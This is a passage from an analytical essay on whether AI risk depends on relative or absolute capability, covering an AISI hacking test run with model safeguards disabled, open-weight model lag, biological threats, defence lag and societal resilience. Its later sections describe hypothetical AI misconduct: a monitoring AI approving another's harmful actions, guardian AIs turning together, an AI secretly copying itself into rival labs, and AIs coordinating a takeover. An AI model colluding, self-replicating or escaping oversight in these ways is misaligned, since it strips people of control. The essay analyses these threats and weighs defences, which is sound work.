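The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said AISI had expected the network to hold out much longer.

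Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with hacking. A mistake in the setup also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Nobody was defending the network during the attack. A real security team might have noticed an intruder during those 15 hours and cut off its access, though many companies have no such team on duty at night.

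Every model faced the same network, so the test compares the models' capabilities, and it shows a large jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. It can't show whether danger depends on a gap or on an absolute level, because a stronger model should do better against an unchanging network in either case. To find out, testers would have to keep the model the same and improve the defence, for example by adding a security team with its own AI tools. Researchers have begun to run contests of this kind. In ten experiments on a simulated company network with AI defenders, AI attackers compromised between 2 and 12 machines each time, but the results on a military network were very different. The network's quality may therefore matter a great deal even when the defenders have AI.

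The result also supports OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached its "Critical" level for hacking. A model can reach this level by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" when given only a general goal. This criterion is partly relative because it depends on what counts as hardened. If companies rebuilt their networks to withstand GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model would need more skill to meet the same definition.

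### How concentrated capability is

Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model, so the lag between these models and the best closed ones is one measure of how concentrated capability is. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), puts the overall lag at about three months. The research group Epoch AI reports a longer lag in hacking, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Earlier in the year, AISI found that two open models matched closed ones released four to seven months before them, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

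A lag this short is less reassuring on the relative view than it would once have been, because a few months can now separate very different abilities. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Seven months later, GPT-6.2 Astra got through a hardened network on every attempt. Someone with a seven-month lead in hacking might therefore be able to break into networks that nobody else could.

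The number of steps completed shows the gap better than the number of months. British and American government testers found that the open-weight model Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while leading American models averaged 28.5, according to TechInformed. These figures understate how concentrated AI capability is, because companies can use their strongest models before releasing them, and someone who downloads a model doesn't also get the hardware to run a hundred thousand copies.

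The spread of capability also helps attackers. The NCSC attributes the recent rise in attacks partly to cheap, capable open models. Open models can prevent a monopoly and still do harm, because being able to download one doesn't by itself improve a small clinic's defences.

### What defenders cannot change

People who believe in an absolute threshold reply that physics and biology don't adapt. Better software won't change how a virus infects a lung cell, so an AI that could design a sufficiently dangerous virus would be dangerous however capable everyone else was. This is the best argument for an absolute threshold. But people can reduce how often a virus reaches anyone's lungs, through ventilation, masks and early testing, and they can develop vaccines. COVID-19 vaccines took less than a year to develop, but the disease killed more than a million people in that time, so these defences may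 be too slow against a disease that spreads quickly.

Controlling the tools is also difficult. In October 2026, AISI reported on attempts to make open-weight protein models safer by removing dangerous material from their training data. This worked, but AISI warned that the protection might not last if somebody trained the model further. But the laws of nature constrain attackers too. An AI that can't calculate how its virus will behave has to test it, which takes time, materials and people who might reveal the plan.

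Another reply is that defence lags behind attack. AISI has found that the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete alone doubles every few months, and that the doubling time is shrinking. Suppose defences are always good enough for the attacks of eight months ago. If attackers' capability doubles every four months, they are four times as capable as the defenders. If it doubles every two months, the same eight-month lag leaves them sixteen times as capable, and under the ratio formula their chance of success rises from 80 to 94 per cent.

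This is a serious problem for defenders, but the argument is a relative one, since halving the lag would bring the attackers' lead back to four. There would be a threshold only if defenders could never catch up past a certain point, perhaps because AI attacks had become too fast for any human organisation to respond to.

### Whose side rival AIs would take

The relative view is most reassuring when rival AIs help restrain one another. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that people can avoid a single AI with overwhelming power, but his hope depends on other powerful AIs checking it, which leaves people relying on those AIs. A monitoring AI might approve harmful actions by the AI it is supposed to watch. Or one company's AI might go rogue, and a second company's AI might do the same when people turned to it for help, even without any agreement between the two.

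Such failures could easily have a common cause. Copies of one model are likely to share its faults, and different companies use similar training methods. Suppose each of a thousand guardian AIs has a 10 per cent chance of turning against people. About 900 will remain loyal if these chances are independent, but if one shared flaw determines whether they all turn, there is a 10 per cent chance that none will. Some apparent rivals might also be the same AI. In one scenario, an AI secretly breaks into competing laboratories and installs copies of itself, so people believe they have several independent guardians when they have only one.

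Carlsmith also points out that several AIs can take over together only if they are all hostile, they can coordinate, and each prefers a share of the gains to an agreement with people. If they act separately, they have to do so within a short period, or people will have time to deal with one before the next one acts. A reader of his earlier essay argued that agents with different values usually trade instead of fighting, as most people do. That makes a violent takeover less likely, but AIs that traded with one another could still accumulate most of the world's wealth and leave people with little influence.

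### Resilience

Societies can also prepare for attacks that aren't prevented. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities.

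Resilience is especially useful against an AI that acts through people, because it works even if no one recognises the plan. A hospital that can work from paper records for a week is harder to cripple, whether the attacker is a criminal, a government or an AI, and no matter which employee opened the wrong message. In Carlsmith's terms, resilience lowers an AI's chance of success and so gives it less reason to try. It helps least with harm that people can't reverse, such as a disease that kills most of those it infects before there is a treatment.

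Slow-moving organisations can both reduce and increase the risk. If hospitals and power companies take years to give AI control of anything important, a rogue system has fewer ways to cause harm. But they may take just as long to replace old equipment and practise working without it, and attackers can strike in the meantime. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (November 2026) warned that years of "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed, and that AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure could come within two years. If they do, an organisation that needs three years to replace its systems won't finish in time.
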